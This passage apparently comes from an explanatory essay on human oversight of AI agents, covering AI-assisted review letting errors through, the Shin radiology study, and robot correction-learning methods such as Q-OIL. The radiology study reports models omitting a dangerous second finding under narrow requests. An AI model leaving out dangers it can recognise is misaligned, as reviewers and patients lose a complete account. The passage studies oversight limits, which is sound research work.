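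Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational, so other differences between the conditions may explain some of the drop. Each kind of help also used a different model, so we can't tell whether the method or the model mattered more. But both assistants had similar effects, and the result is worrying for training. If an agent learned from these judgements, 79 per cent of Sonnet's errors would have got through with the help, compared with 63 per cent without it.

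People are worth asking because, in the same data, their errors overlapped less with each model's errors (a correlation of 0.41) than the two models' errors did with each other (0.60). A rule that picked the right answer whenever either the unaided people or Sonnet had it would have been right 78 per cent of the time. The researchers tried to build such a rule from confidence scores, but across 260 set-ups, even the best rule for each did 0.3 points worse on average than using only the better of the two sources.

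Giving people evidence without a verdict may work better. Shi and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who saw only search results and evidence relied on AI more appropriately. They also suggest having people make their own judgment before they see the AI's answer, but this did not help the doctors who listened to heart sounds.

The wording of a request strongly affects what an AI reviewer reports. Shin, whose work on omissions by AI models drew on the gorilla experiments, wrote 64 radiology cases that each contained a lung nodule and a second, dangerous finding, such as a collapsed lung under pressure. When asked to report everything significant, four models mentioned the second finding almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, they mentioned the second finding in only 8 to 53 per cent of cases. When told to report only the nodule, all four followed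 the instruction and never mentioned the second finding.

These models are now well behind the best, and one leading model in the wider set of seven kept reporting the dangers. But asking an AI reviewer whether the billing function totals charges correctly is a similarly narrow request, and the reviewer might not mention a deleted backup. Shin's remedy was to ask a separate AI critic an open-ended question. In a test of 24 cases, the critic recovered every omitted finding, because models could recognise these dangers when asked openly. A missing rule about refunds is harder to find, since no reviewer can identify it without knowing what the gym wants.

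### Getting more out of each correction

Some researchers try to learn more from the corrections they already have, including from when a person grabs a robot's arm, rather than looking for more errors. In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) used recordings of 120 people correcting a robot that put coloured shapes into holes, the same task as in the earlier robot-arm experiment. They trained one model to predict when people step in, given the robot's path and the right hole, and another to predict where a push is heading. Multiplying the two probabilities for each possible hole gives a combined guess about which hole is right. If the first push fits the blue and green holes equally well, but a correction at that moment is three times as likely when blue is right, the odds are three to one for blue.

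Timing improved the guess at the start of a correction, which could let a robot respond before the person finishes pushing. The benefit disappeared when the researchers included corrections from the last tenth of the robot's path. Timing also did not improve the guess after the person let go, because people usually released the arm right next to the correct hole.

*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) also uses what the robot did before the person stepped in. The method turns each correction into a set of comparisons, ranking the corrected path above the path the robot had planned. The most successful version also ranks each moment before the correction above the next, on the theory that people watch the situation get worse until they will no longer tolerate it. In tests on 876 corrections, the comparisons from before the correction were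 good at predicting when people would step in, and those from after it were good at identifying the goal.

The assumption of steady decline suits a robot arm that drifts off course, but it would mislead a learner about the coding agent that entered the wrong folder at step 2 and showed no sign of trouble until step 23. The learner would rate the steps around the mistake above all the later ones.

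*Q-OIL* starts from the finding that people's corrections are often worse than what the robot could eventually do. It gives the robot a small bonus for the steps in which a person had control, which encourages the robot to explore similar actions rather than copy the corrections. An ordinary learning method would pass some of this bonus back to the steps that led up to the correction, and so reward the robot for actions that made the correction necessary. *Q-OIL* avoids this by keeping two estimates of how good each action is, one with the bonus and one without, and using only the second to value what comes next. The bonus fades as corrections become rarer. On three tasks with a real robot arm, success rates were 10 to 50 per cent higher than with the methods it was compared against, and people did almost 30 per cent less correcting.

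The robot in those tests also received a reward for completing the task, whether or not anyone stepped in, so a failure nobody noticed could still reduce its total reward. The gym has no such signal for refunds, because the only automatic check on the billing function is a set of tests that the function passes.

An error that draws no reaction adds nothing to the bonus in *Q-OIL*, and Wang and Fitzgerald's method learns only from runs that someone corrected. Better timing models don't change this. If the developer reacts the same way to a function that ignores refunds as to one that subtracts them, both produce the same record of corrections, and no method that learns only from that record can distinguish them.

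When people notice only some errors of a given type, weighting the corrected ones more heavily can help. For example, if an agent made a hundred refund bugs and people corrected five, the developer can count each correction twenty times. Only an audit or planted errors can show the developer that people catch one bug in twenty, and weighting can't help with a type of error that nobody has ever corrected.
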